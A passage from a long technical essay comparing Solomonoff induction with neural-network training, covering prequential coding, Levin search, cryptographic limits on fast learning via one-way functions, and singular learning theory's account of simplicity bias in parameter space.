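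Prequential coding gives a better measure. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same training code and random seed, and the sender wants to transmit a data set. The sender transmits the first batch in a code that treats all possibilities as equally likely, and each side trains its own copy of the network on it. The sender then encodes the second batch using the network's predictions, so that each item takes about as many bits as the network's log loss on it. Both sides train again, and the process repeats until all the data has been sent. The receiver then has the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any parameters.

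The length of the whole message is the network's total log loss, with each item scored before the network trains on it, plus the length of the training code. The theorem about M bounds the same kind of total. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied the method to image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They found that deep networks compress the labels of their training images well, even when the parameters far outnumber the images. They saw this as support for Solomonoff's approach.

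We can estimate how much the network learned by subtracting from the message's length the number of bits needed to send the data if the receiver had the final network from the start. Suppose the ten-billion-parameter network trains on 100 billion tokens and, to use invented but not absurd numbers, its loss exceeds its final value by 6 bits per token over the first billion tokens, 1 bit over the next 9 billion, and 0.1 bits over the remaining 90 billion. The difference is 6 + 9 + 9 = 24 billion bits, about a seventh of the space the parameters take up.

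Prequential coding still overestimates the length of the shortest description. A network that learns slowly needs extra bits to encode more of the examples, so the method assigns it more information than a quick learner that ends up with the same function. If a network needs a million examples to learn a rule that fits into 41 bits, the estimate includes the extra bits used while it was learning.

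Yet no plausible correction would reduce billions of bits to 41, and the number of operations needed per bit also grows much more slowly in training than in Levin search. By the formula, the run in the example takes 6 × 10^21 operations. With that many, Levin search would complete 65 phases and find programs of 25 bits that run for 2^40 steps. The network uses about 10^10 operations for each of the first 6 billion bits and 6 × 10^11 for each of the last 9 billion, a sixtyfold increase. In Levin search, six extra bits are enough to increase the number of operations by that much.

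Training a network takes less computation than program search in large part because training can take information directly from the data. Much of what a language model learns consists of names, dates and phrases that appear in its training text. Levin search generates each program in full before checking it against the data, so it has to guess every bit.

Program search also starts from scratch, whereas people supply the network's design and training code. A thousand characters of such code take up 8,000 bits, so Levin search would need 2^8000 times the code's running time to find it. The compute used in one training run doesn't include the decades of research behind that code.

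### Programs and circuits

The two methods also search for different kinds of object. A trained network is a circuit, a fixed arrangement of operations through which every input passes once. It does the same amount of work on an easy input as on a hard one. A program can go round a loop for as long as the input requires, or forever, whereas anyone who trains a network knows beforehand how long each prediction will take. (A language model that writes out intermediate steps runs its circuit again for each token, which brings it closer to a program with a loop.)

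In the comments on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 forum essay, one participant argued that none of this matters much, because networks can express any circuit and another universal language could therefore improve on them by at most a constant. The participant also argued that a sufficiently wide network trained by SGD searches all circuits up to its own depth at once, because its overlapping subcircuits share intermediate results. Another participant agreed that a big network can search through smaller ones, but objected that Solomonoff induction mixes Turing machines, which have unlimited memory. A fixed transformer cannot even add 1 to arbitrarily long binary numbers, because it runs out of space.

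The objection seems right to me as far as the constant is concerned, though the claim about SGD is the shakier one.

A wide network contains a vast number of small circuits, but a training step computes one slope per parameter, not a separate score for each circuit. The constant in the invariance theorem comes from comparing machines that accept inputs of every length, whereas a circuit accepts inputs of only one length.

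*PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) uses the theorem that if a Turing machine takes t steps, some circuit does the same job with at most about t × log2 t gates, times a factor that depends on the machine. For 2^40 steps, this is about 44 trillion gates before that factor. This is only an upper limit, but it means a 41-bit program may correspond to a circuit larger than anyone could train.

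### How much data programs could save

A learner can find a rule with a short description from few examples. Suppose it picks the shortest program that agrees with all the examples, and the true rule has 41 bits. There are fewer than 2^42 programs of at most that length. A program that is wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs agrees with m random examples with a probability of at most 0.9^m. With about 340 examples, the chance that any such program agrees with them all is below 1 per cent. Language models train on billions or trillions of tokens, so program search could need far less data, although it takes a very long time.

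Pinon and colleagues asked how much data a learner could save by using programs instead of networks. The learner has to find an unknown yes-or-no function of n input bits. It always chooses the shortest description that fits the examples, and the analysis ignores the time this takes. The researchers compared a learner that describes functions as programs (Turing machines) with one that describes them as circuits, and proved that the results for circuits also hold for simple neural networks. The gain is the largest ratio, over all such functions, of the number of examples the circuit learner needs to the number the program learner needs.

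Without a time limit, the gain is at least on the order of 2^n/n. But the functions behind this result are extremely slow to compute, so it has little practical meaning. When the programs must finish in polynomial time, the gain is still at least nearly proportional to n.

The proof uses parity, the function that says whether the number of 1s in an n-bit input is odd. A program can loop over the input, so neither its length nor the number of examples it needs depends on n. A circuit has to connect to every bit. If there are too few examples, the shortest circuit that fits them is too small to do this, and a circuit that ignores even one bit gets parity right exactly half the time. For inputs of 1,000 bits, programs could therefore need on the order of 1,000 times fewer examples than circuits.

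Whether the gain can grow faster than n is a hard open question. If it never does, then P ≠ NP. If someone proved that it does by the usual counting of descriptions, the proof would also yield a problem that is solvable in polynomial time but needs circuits that grow faster than n. Nobody has proved that for any such problem. In the other direction, circuits never save more than a constant factor over unrestricted programs, as far as the counting argument can show.

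The networks in this analysis use each parameter in only one place. Transformers and recurrent networks apply the same parameters at many positions in the input, much as a loop repeats the same instructions. A recurrent network that reads one bit at a time can compute parity for any n with a few parameters, so the gain may be much smaller for such designs. Pinon and colleagues leave that case to later work. The analysis also does not describe gradient descent, which does not look for the shortest circuit.

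### What "cheap" can mean

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so "cheap" has to refer to how the cost grows. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the cost of a training run. If Levin search cost as much per step as Grok 4 did per operation, raising its limit on program length from 41 bits to 51 would bring the cost to about $440 billion. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take another 26 years before Levin search could reach programs of 100 bits that run for 2^40 steps.

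The formula for training gives the compute a run uses whether or not the network learns anything, so a run of the same size on random noise uses just as much. Training takes polynomial time in the number of parameters and tokens. The second premise supports the argument only if the numbers of parameters and tokens a network needs also grow no faster than polynomially with the length of the rule it has to learn. A universal method takes exponential time but has a guarantee that covers all the data in its class, while the evidence for networks comes from the data people have tried.

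## Why no fast method can match universal induction on all data

Cryptographers design short, fast programs whose output Solomonoff induction would learn to predict from a small sample. But if a widely held assumption is true, no polynomial-time learner, including gradient descent on a neural network, can predict that output noticeably better than by guessing.

### Functions that are hard to undo

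The assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplication is the best-known candidate. A computer can multiply two primes of a thousand digits each in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

Formally, an inverter is an algorithm, possibly randomized, that receives f(x) for a random n-bit x and looks for any input that gives the same output. The function f is one-way if it is computable in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time inverter succeeds with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every positive constant c.

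Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every quickly computable function has a fast inverter. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, name candidate one-way functions based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A large quantum computer would break the first two kinds.

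The learning problem uses a related object, the pseudorandom function f_u, where the key u is a random string of n bits. Anyone who has the key can quickly compute f_u(x) for every input x. No polynomial-time algorithm can tell f_u from a function whose every value came from a separate coin toss without the key, even if it can choose inputs and see the outputs. As Goldberg and colleagues recount, pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

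### A cipher as a learning problem

AES-128 is a widely used cipher that uses a 128-bit key to turn each 128-bit input into a 128-bit output. Cryptographers expect it to behave like a pseudorandom function. Suppose we encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under a random key and join the outputs into one stream of bits. The learner has to predict the next bit.

The program that generates the stream consists of the cipher's code, a counter and the key. Suppose the code and counter take 4,000 bits and the key takes 128, for a total of 4,128. By the theorem about M, Solomonoff induction has a total log loss of at most 4,128 bits and makes at most 4,128 wrong guesses, no matter how long the stream is. The speed priors have similar guarantees because the program is both short and fast.

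A learner that knows the cipher but not the key needs only a few hundred bits of output to predict the rest. There are 2^128 possible keys, and a wrong key reproduces m given bits with a probability of about 2^-m, so about 2^(128-m) wrong keys match m bits of the stream. After 128 bits, one wrong key remains on average. After 256 bits, the chance that any wrong key remains is about 2^-128.

Finding the right key takes the most computation. Enumeration takes up to 2^128 trials, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if each trial took a single operation, the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4 would be enough to test only about one key in 680 billion.

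A much faster learner would break the cipher, even if it never found the key. Suppose that after seeing a million random inputs with the first bit of each output, a learner predicts this bit for new inputs with 51 per cent accuracy. We are given a box that contains either the cipher with a random key or a truly random function. To find out which, we train the learner on a million answers from the box and test it on 100,000 new inputs. If the box contains the cipher, the learner should get about 51,000 right. If it contains a random function, the new answers are unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so it should get about 50,000 right, with a standard deviation of about 158. If we decide that the box contains the cipher whenever the learner gets more than 50,500 right, we will be wrong less than once in a thousand times. This test is fast, and no fast test is supposed to be able to tell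 a pseudorandom function from a random one.

Goldberg and colleagues prove this in general. Their proof covers even learners whose advantage over guessing, averaged over random keys and inputs, is as small as 1 divided by a polynomial in the key length n. It applies to families of functions whose key length can grow. For a key of exactly 128 bits, 2^128 is a constant and "polynomial time" has no meaning, so the case for AES's security is that nobody has published an attack much faster than trying the keys.

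The proof covers training a network as long as the numbers of parameters and examples are polynomial in n. With its key fixed, the cipher is a circuit of some tens of thousands of logic gates. A network of moderate size can imitate this circuit if its parameters have the right values, but gradient descent cannot find those values from examples. On a million bits of the stream, the trained network's log loss would be about a million bits, compared with at most 4,128 for M.

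Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that pseudorandom functions make small circuits unlearnable in general. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Michael Kearns and Valiant extended the result to simpler functions, including threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. Each gate in such a circuit takes a weighted vote of its inputs, and Goldberg and colleagues describe these circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks. Kearns and Valiant showed that if certain problems from number theory are hard, such as breaking the RSA cryptosystem, then no polynomial-time learner can do even slightly better than chance on all such circuits and all distributions of inputs, whatever form its hypothesis takes. So even when a shallow network can compute a function, there may be no fast way to train it to do so.

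The defying sequence described earlier needs no unproven assumption, but it defeats only one predictor. A pseudorandom function defeats all fast learners at once and takes little compute to evaluate.

### If one-way functions did not exist

The connection also holds in the other direction. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested that without one-way functions there would be a fast form of Solomonoff induction, which they called universal extrapolation. To extrapolate a program that tosses coins and prints a string, we look at the first part of the string and continue it with the same probabilities as the program. Extrapolation is universal if fast algorithms can do this for every polynomial-time program.

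If one-way functions did not exist, fast algorithms could invert every quickly computable function on most of its outputs. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that fast algorithms could then also choose almost uniformly at random among all the inputs that lead to a given output. We can apply this to the function that feeds random bits to the reference machine, stops it after t steps and returns the first part of what it has printed. Given the data so far, the algorithm returns a random series of bits that would make the machine print these data. We then run the machine on these bits and read what it prints next.

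The probability that the tosses begin with a program p is proportional to 2^-|p|, which is the weight of p in M. In the first example of this report, program A had 12 bits and program B had 20, so the inverter would return A 256 times as often as B, without running through all the other programs.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives an exact version. One-way functions do not exist if and only if, for every polynomial-time program that tosses coins and every polynomial p(n), a fast algorithm can recover suitable tosses from the program's output with an error of at most 1/p(n) at infinitely many input lengths n.

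Impagliazzo and Levin had published neither a formal definition of universal extrapolation nor a proof. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied both. They considered sources that start from a secret of s bits, chosen by a fast random process, and then print one item after another, possibly changing their internal state as they go. The cipher with its random key is such a source. They proved that one-way functions do not exist if and only if a single fast learner can handle every source of this kind without knowing its program. (Their theorem uses a weaker sort of one-way function, which may be easy to invert at some input lengths as long as it is hard at infinitely many others.)

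The learner predicts the distribution of the next item to within an error of ε at all but a fraction δ of the positions. It needs about s/(ε^2 × δ) items to do this, as many as Solomonoff induction needs with no time limit. For a 128-bit secret (s = 128), with ε and δ both 0.1, that is 128,000 items, ignoring constant factors. An earlier learner by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum had to be given the source's program and needed about s/(ε^4 × δ^2) items, or 128 million in the same example.

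Hirahara and Nanashima's learner is fast for typical secrets but not for all of them. Its running time grows exponentially with the secret's computational depth. A string's depth is roughly how many bits longer its shortest program becomes if the program has to finish within t steps. A string is deep if it has a short program but every such program takes a very long time to run. Fast random processes hardly ever produce deep strings. Up to a constant factor, the chance of a depth above k bits is at most t/2^k. For a million steps and 60 bits, this bound is about one in a trillion.

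They also found that several learning problems are either all easy or all hard on average. If fast learners could do slightly better than guessing on random functions from every quickly generated family, even by choosing their own inputs, one-way functions would not exist. Fast learners could then predict typical data from every fast source almost as well as possible. So if gradient descent improved enough to do slightly better than guessing on all pseudorandom functions, that would break most of cryptography and make possible nearly everything that universal induction offers for quickly generated data.

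### The shortest program as a hard problem

Universal induction favours short programs, so finding the length of the shortest program for given data should also be hard. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length n of x and at least slightly larger than n. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

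The hardness is mild because most strings are incompressible. Only about one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, so an algorithm that always answers n, the string's length, is nearly right almost every time. The hard part is recognising the rare exceptions.

Liu and Pass use this difficulty to build a one-way function. The function takes a number l and a string of bits, runs the first l bits as a program for t steps, and returns l together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert it could compute K^t(z) by trying to invert it on (1, z), (2, z), (3, z) and so on, since the first success gives the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

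For the converse, Liu and Pass use generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The seed and the generator's code together form a short description of the output, while a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm for K^t could therefore tell the generator's outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that errs on a small share of strings might err on these outputs, so they construct a generator whose outputs make up a large enough share of all strings to prevent this.

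A similar theorem applies to compressing data rather than measuring how far they can be compressed. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), one-way functions exist if and only if nearly optimal compression is hard on average for some source that is quick to sample.

These equivalences concern typical data. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, proved the theorem described earlier, that fast induction is possible if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity can be estimated quickly. The theorem covers every fast source, including those with deep secrets, but it needs the stronger assumption that the estimates are reliable for all strings.

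Prediction may also be easier than finding a short program. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) studies learning problems in which no rule has to fit the labels exactly. It shows that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to approximate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that fits the labels well enough. As far as anyone knows, NP could be hard on average even if one-way functions do not exist. Fast learners could then predict typical data well, even though the shortest explanations of those data would be hard to find.

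Fast quantum algorithms probably cannot match universal induction on all data either. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that no fast quantum algorithm can perform universal induction on quantum data if "one-way puzzles" exist. A quantum computer can quickly generate such a puzzle together with an answer, but cannot quickly find an answer from the puzzle alone.

### Which data allow fast prediction

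Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper also contains a theorem, which needs no unproven assumptions, about which sources a fast method can predict. It uses a form of prequential coding, which we used above to estimate how much a network learns, but with random time-limited programs in place of the network. We cut the data into blocks of n bits and let the programs read all earlier blocks. If a random program prints the next block with probability q, encoding that block takes -log2 q bits. A source counts as compressible if the expected total code length exceeds the source's entropy, the lowest average length any code can reach, by at most ε bits per bit of data.

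They proved that a source is compressible in this sense for every fixed ε, with a suitable block length and time limit, if and only if fast prediction of the next bit is possible at every fixed accuracy. The predictor in the proof runs random programs that can read the earlier blocks until the output of one begins with the known bits of the current block, then predicts that program's next bit. Because the block length is constant, the average number of attempts is bounded by a constant, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time. If any fast method can predict a source to a given accuracy, a version of this predictor can too.

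Hirahara and Nanashima concede that a large hidden constant may make the algorithm too slow in practice. As a rough calculation, suppose the best fast predictor for some source is a 100-bit program. The random program must contain that predictor again for each block, which adds an overhead of about 100 bits per block. To keep this overhead below 0.1 bits per bit of data, each block must be about 1,000 bits long, and matching most of such a block by chance can take nearly 2^1000 attempts. The exponential dependence on program length is now part of the constant, as in Hutter's algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether some method could combine their algorithm's guarantee with the practical performance of large language models.

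### Ciphers and natural data

If one-way functions exist, gradient descent has not closed the gap between universal induction and fast learning in general. On the strict reading of the third premise, deep learning would find every regularity that a short, fast program can produce, and would therefore break ciphers. Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between the success of machine learning and the hardness theorems, since nobody has shown that practical methods learn arbitrary circuits or break standard cryptography. Whatever insight deep learning embodies must concern the particular data on which it succeeds. (Parity functions also defeat gradient descent, but other fast algorithms learn them, so that failure needs a separate explanation.)

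The learner fails on the cipher even when nobody chooses the data to frustrate it. The key is random, the inputs can be random, and the learner fails on average over both. The result therefore isn't open to the objection that these theorems are about worst cases, which may not arise in natural data. That objection would apply to a theorem showing only that some hard instance exists, because a learner might never meet that instance.

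However, the average is over the keys and inputs of one source. If one-way functions exist, some quickly generated sources are hard to predict, but photographs, weather records and English prose need not be among them. I think the objection supports the narrower claim that failure on ciphers is weak evidence of how well networks do on the data people usually give them.

Simplicity alone doesn't explain how natural data differ from ciphers. Voitovych and colleagues point to the common belief in the natural sciences that simple, efficient mechanisms govern natural processes, but a cipher is also a simple, efficient mechanism. A learner with unlimited time that preferred short programs, or short and fast ones, would find a cipher's rule as readily as a law of physics. So the claim that networks succeed because the world is simple and they favour simple functions doesn't explain why they can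 find the simple function behind natural data but not the one behind a cipher.

Voitovych and colleagues give linear dynamical systems as an example of additional structure that helps. In such a system, each state is a list of n numbers, and the next state is a fixed n-by-n matrix times the current state, plus random noise. If the system does not amplify its state exponentially, their learner can label the states in time polynomial in n and the number of items, provided that it can call a routine that finds the best-fitting rule in the given class. The gap between its error rate and the best rule's tends to zero, even if the effect of the starting state never fades. This works because the learner can quickly simulate how a given sequence might continue, which is the step that is hard for arbitrary fast processes.

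Natural data may also contain cipher-like parts. Text from the web includes encrypted messages and hashes, which are short scrambled strings computed from files, and some physical processes may scramble their starting conditions just as thoroughly. When a network's loss on such data stops falling, the remaining loss could come from noise or from a rule that Solomonoff induction would find. If one-way functions exist, no fast test can always distinguish the two. Experiments can therefore show that networks learn some rules, but cannot in general measure how much regularity the networks have missed.

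## Whether simple functions fill most of a network's parameter space

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, most of which give useless answers on new cases. The loss doesn't reward simplicity, so if training tends to produce simple functions, something else must cause it. According to the volume argument, the cause is that simple functions take up far more of the parameter space than complicated ones. They also take up far more of the space of programs. If the argument holds, training a network might be a rough version of Solomonoff induction that takes far less computation.

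### Counting equivalent programs

Suppose we pick a 30-bit program at random, with every program equally likely. If one rule needs 10 particular bits and the machine never reads the other 20, then 2^20 programs, or about a million, implement that rule. Only 2^5 = 32 programs implement a rule that needs 25 particular bits. We are therefore 32,768 times as likely to get the first rule as the second.

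The first rule's share of all the programs is 2^20/2^30 = 2^-10, the same weight that M gives to a 10-bit program. Weighting long programs equally therefore produces the same preference for simplicity as Solomonoff's weighting of programs by length. In the essay *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) tries to extend this count to neural networks.

### Parameters that make no difference

Different settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function. Because parameters are real numbers, we measure the volume of these settings instead of counting them. A function's volume is the probability that randomly drawn parameters make the network compute that function, or one very close to it.

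Any setting of a network's parameters can be changed in some ways without changing the function the network computes. For example, if a unit replaces negative sums with zero, we can double its incoming parameters and halve its outgoing ones. Complicated functions have this freedom too, so it doesn't favour simple ones. The volume argument depends on simple functions having more freedom than others, which is plausible. If a function needs only 10 of a layer's 100 units, the outgoing parameters of the other 90 can be zero, and then their incoming parameters can take any value.

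Even a network with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose the network computes a × b × x, with a and b drawn uniformly at random between -1 and 1. The product a × b lies within 0.001 of 0 in about 0.79 per cent of draws, but within 0.001 of 0.5 in only 0.07 per cent. This is because a value of either parameter close enough to 0 makes the product close to 0 whatever the other parameter is, while a product near 0.5 requires b to be close to 0.5/a.

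In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, uses "degeneracy" to mean any way of changing a network's parameters without changing its function. Classical statistics mostly assumes there is no degeneracy. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over some twenty years, drops that assumption.

### How fast the volume shrinks

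The learner in this theory is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which gives a weight to every parameter setting. After each example, it multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that setting gave to the correct answer. The resulting weights are the posterior. The learner's prediction is the average of all the networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Solomonoff induction works the same way, but with programs instead of parameter settings.

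Murfet explains the theory's central quantity with sums of squares. Suppose a network has ten parameters. Near one solution, the loss rises with the square of the distance in all ten directions. Near another, it rises this way in only eight directions and stays constant in the other two. The settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε lie within about √ε of the solution in each direction where the loss rises, so their volume is proportional to ε^5 near the first solution and ε^4 near the second. Making ε ten times smaller shrinks the first volume 100,000-fold and the second 10,000-fold.

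The exponent is called the learning coefficient, λ. Here it is half the number of directions that affect the loss, which gives 5 for the first solution and 4 for the second. This rule doesn't hold for solutions with more complicated shapes, but λ still measures how fast the low-loss volume shrinks.

After n examples, a setting that loses much more than 1/n per example has fallen noticeably behind in total, so the posterior keeps a volume of roughly n^-λ. This gives the main terms of Watanabe's formula for the Bayesian learner's total log loss, which he calls the free energy:

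free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the best setting's average loss on the data, and the logarithm is natural. The remaining terms grow no faster than log log n.

Suppose the solution with λ = 5 has a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example than the one with λ = 4. After 1,000 examples, its total loss is lower by 1, but its complexity penalty is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The posterior therefore favours the simpler, less accurate solution. If we ignore the smaller terms, the two solutions have equal posterior weight at about 9,100 examples, and after that the posterior shifts to the more accurate one. Researchers call this shift a phase transition.

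The term λ log n corresponds to the program length |p| in the bound on M's loss. It grows with the data because more examples determine the parameters more precisely, so more of their digits have to be right. The formula describes the limit of very many examples, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues against relying too heavily on that limit when discussing how networks learn.

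### The missing step from networks to programs

Watanabe's theorems assume that all examples come independently from one source, so they have little bearing on a network that learned to recognise animals in outdoor photographs and then has to recognise them indoors. Bushnaq derives a bound without this assumption for a network that assigns probabilities to yes-or-no labels.

Pick any parameter setting w. Let v be the share of parameter space in which the network's log probabilities stay within ε of those at w, for every possible input. Then after N labels,

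the learner's total loss ≤ the total loss of w + log2(1/v) + Nε.

The proof is the same as the one for M, with the share v in place of a program's weight 2^-|p|. The extra term Nε appears because the settings in that share match w only to within ε on each label. If v is 2^-1000 and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w over 100,000 labels, or about a hundredth of a bit per label.

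The bound relates to simplicity only if functions with short programs take up large volumes of parameter space. Bushnaq states two conjectures that connect networks to programs but doesn't prove either of them.

His first conjecture is that a learner that weighs programs predicts about as well as the Bayesian network learner, given enough time and memory to simulate the network. He guesses that something like this is true. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) now gives a proof of a version for M, which has no time limit. The proof uses a single program that draws a random parameter setting and then prints data with the probabilities the network assigns at that setting. No program can write down a real number in full, so this one starts with a coarse region of parameter space and narrows it as it prints, fast enough that rounding changes the log probability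 of the t-th item by at most 1/t^2. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65, so rounding in total changes the probability of the data by a factor of at most about 5.2, however long the data are.

M gives this program some weight, so for independent data from one source, M's total loss is at most nL + λ log n plus smaller terms. The proof requires, among other things, that no setting of the parameters gives any outcome a probability below some fixed positive minimum. The bound shows that Solomonoff induction does at least about as well as Bayesian learning with networks. The general theorem about M already led us to expect this, but the appearance of λ in the bound is new.

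The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction depends on the opposite direction, Bushnaq's second conjecture. Under this conjecture, the network learner predicts nearly as well as any program within given limits on time and memory, with an added loss of the program's length plus a constant. He thinks this is false for networks in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. The conjecture might hold for designs that can simulate a computer, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. He first expected that ability to be enough, but the proof for transformers was harder than he thought.

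Programs are easy to count because the unread bits at the end can take any value. *From SLT to AIT* calls these "garbage bits". A network uses all its parameters on every input, so parameters that the computation doesn't need can still disturb it unless something shields it from them. Bushnaq's attempts to build such a shield kept producing a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length. If the factor were 2, a 100-bit program would have a 2^-200 share of parameter space instead of 2^-100. Networks would still favour simple functions, but the bound on their extra loss would double. S_Fast also favours short programs more steeply, because it counts length twice.

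### Programs that compute the same function

Two programs with identical output can also differ in volume. Murfet and Troiani (2025) study this in *Programs as Singularities*, using Turing machines whose instruction tables are slightly random. In an ordinary table, each entry specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. In their version, each entry is a probability distribution, and the machine samples from it every time it uses that entry. The tables then form a continuous space, with ordinary machines at its corners. For two symbols and three states, the space has 30 dimensions.

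A Bayesian learner is given inputs with their correct yes-or-no answers and has to find the machine. If several ordinary machines answer every input correctly, they have the same loss, so when the number of examples n is large, the posterior favours the one with the smallest λ by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ.

Error correction can lower λ. Suppose a machine misreads one entry with a small probability w, and a misreading always makes the answer wrong. Its excess loss then grows like w^2. A second machine reads the entry three times and follows the majority. It fails only if at least two readings are wrong, which has a probability of about 3w^2, so its excess loss grows like w^4. The w direction contributes 1/2 to λ for the first machine and 1/4 for the second. With a million examples and no other differences between the machines, the posterior would favour the second by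 a factor of about 30.

So the posterior gives more weight to programs that tolerate errors, and these need not be the shortest. Murfet and Troiani prove a close relation between a machine's λ and how errors spread through its computation, but their results concern noisy Turing machines, not neural networks. They also caution that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter for inferring programs.

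### What random networks compute

For small networks, we can check the volume argument by drawing parameters at random and recording which functions the network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits can form 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them.

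They drew up to 10^10 parameter settings. Some functions came up many times, though we would not expect any to repeat if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies followed a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89 × r), so the most common function fills slightly more than 1 per cent of parameter space. If the law holds down to the rarest function, probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10^10 draws are too few to measure frequencies below 10^-10.

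Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by listing its 128 outputs as a string and testing how well Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten it. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity on this measure. Using the size of the function's smallest logical formula instead gave similar results. Changing the distribution from which they drew the parameters had little effect.

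They also tested a larger, four-layer network on 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. With random parameters, the network assigned a label to each image, and the more probable labellings again tended to be simpler.

These measures of complexity are much weaker than Kolmogorov complexity. Lempel-Ziv compression finds repeated patterns but misses many regularities that a short program can express. The experiments therefore show that random networks favour some kinds of simplicity, but not that they weight functions as M does. The general result that Valle Pérez and colleagues use doesn't show this either. It limits how probable a complex output can be when a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs. As they point out, it doesn't prove that a given procedure is biased, only what form any bias would take.

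A large volume does lead to good predictions if the learner picks at random among the settings that fit. Let P be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly. For a learner that draws its function from the prior but keeps only functions that fit, they apply a known bound on the error rate. With a probability of at least 1 - δ over the choice of examples,

-ln(1 - error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m - 1).

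If m = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and P = 2^-1000, the right side is about 0.071, so the error is at most 7 per cent. For random yes-or-no labels, P is typically around 2^-10,000, and the bound rises to about 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

### Drawing a solution and descending to one

To apply this bound to real training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error roughly uniformly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests this assumption for several standard networks and data sets. The researchers trained each network to zero error many times, estimated how often it arrived at each function, and compared these frequencies with the functions' Bayesian probabilities given zero error on the same training set. The two correlated well, and a tiny fraction of functions, all highly probable, accounted for most of the training runs.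 The researchers concluded that SGD behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian learner and is not the main source of the preference for simple functions.

That is good evidence for the volume argument in the cases tested. But when probabilities vary over many orders of magnitude, two sets of them can correlate well and still differ by large factors for individual functions. The paper discusses "second order effects", in which trained networks depart from the Bayesian prediction.

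The objection to treating SGD as a sampler is that a solution's volume gives the probability of drawing it at random from the whole parameter space, whereas gradient descent starts at one point and moves in small steps. It can reach a solution only through a series of networks that each improve on the last. A solution with a large volume may have no such path leading to it.

Suppose two functions A and B both fit the data. A takes up 10 per cent of parameter space, and the loss is flat all around it. B takes up 1 per cent, but the loss slopes down towards it from a region that covers 60 per cent of the space, including B itself. If we draw parameter settings at random and keep those that fit, we get A ten times as often as B. If we start gradient descent at random points, 10 per cent of the runs start in A and stay there, 60 per cent end in B, and the remaining 30 per cent start where the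 loss is flat and never reach either function. Gradient descent therefore finds B six times as often as A.

Parity is the standard example of a function that has a short program but is hard for gradient descent to learn. Even when training succeeds, if each solution has to be a small modification of an earlier, worse one, the network may end up with a patchwork of parts that were easy to learn separately, even where a more compact solution takes up more of parameter space.

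Networks trained with methods other than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also generalise well. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite gradient-free methods, and studies in which plain gradient descent came within a few percentage points of SGD. The randomness of SGD is therefore unlikely to explain why networks generalise. These results are weaker evidence that networks generalise because simple functions fill most of the parameter space, since a gradient-free method may still work by improving one network in small steps.

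In principle, gradient descent can sample from the posterior if we add random noise of the right strength to every step, equally in all directions. Over a long enough run, the parameters then visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) works out when the noise from SGD's random batches would have this effect. The noise would have to be the same everywhere in parameter space and equally strong in every direction. We have no reason to expect ordinary training to meet these conditions. For instance, when a network fits every example exactly under the squared error, every batch has a gradient of zero, so SGD stops at the first such point it reaches.

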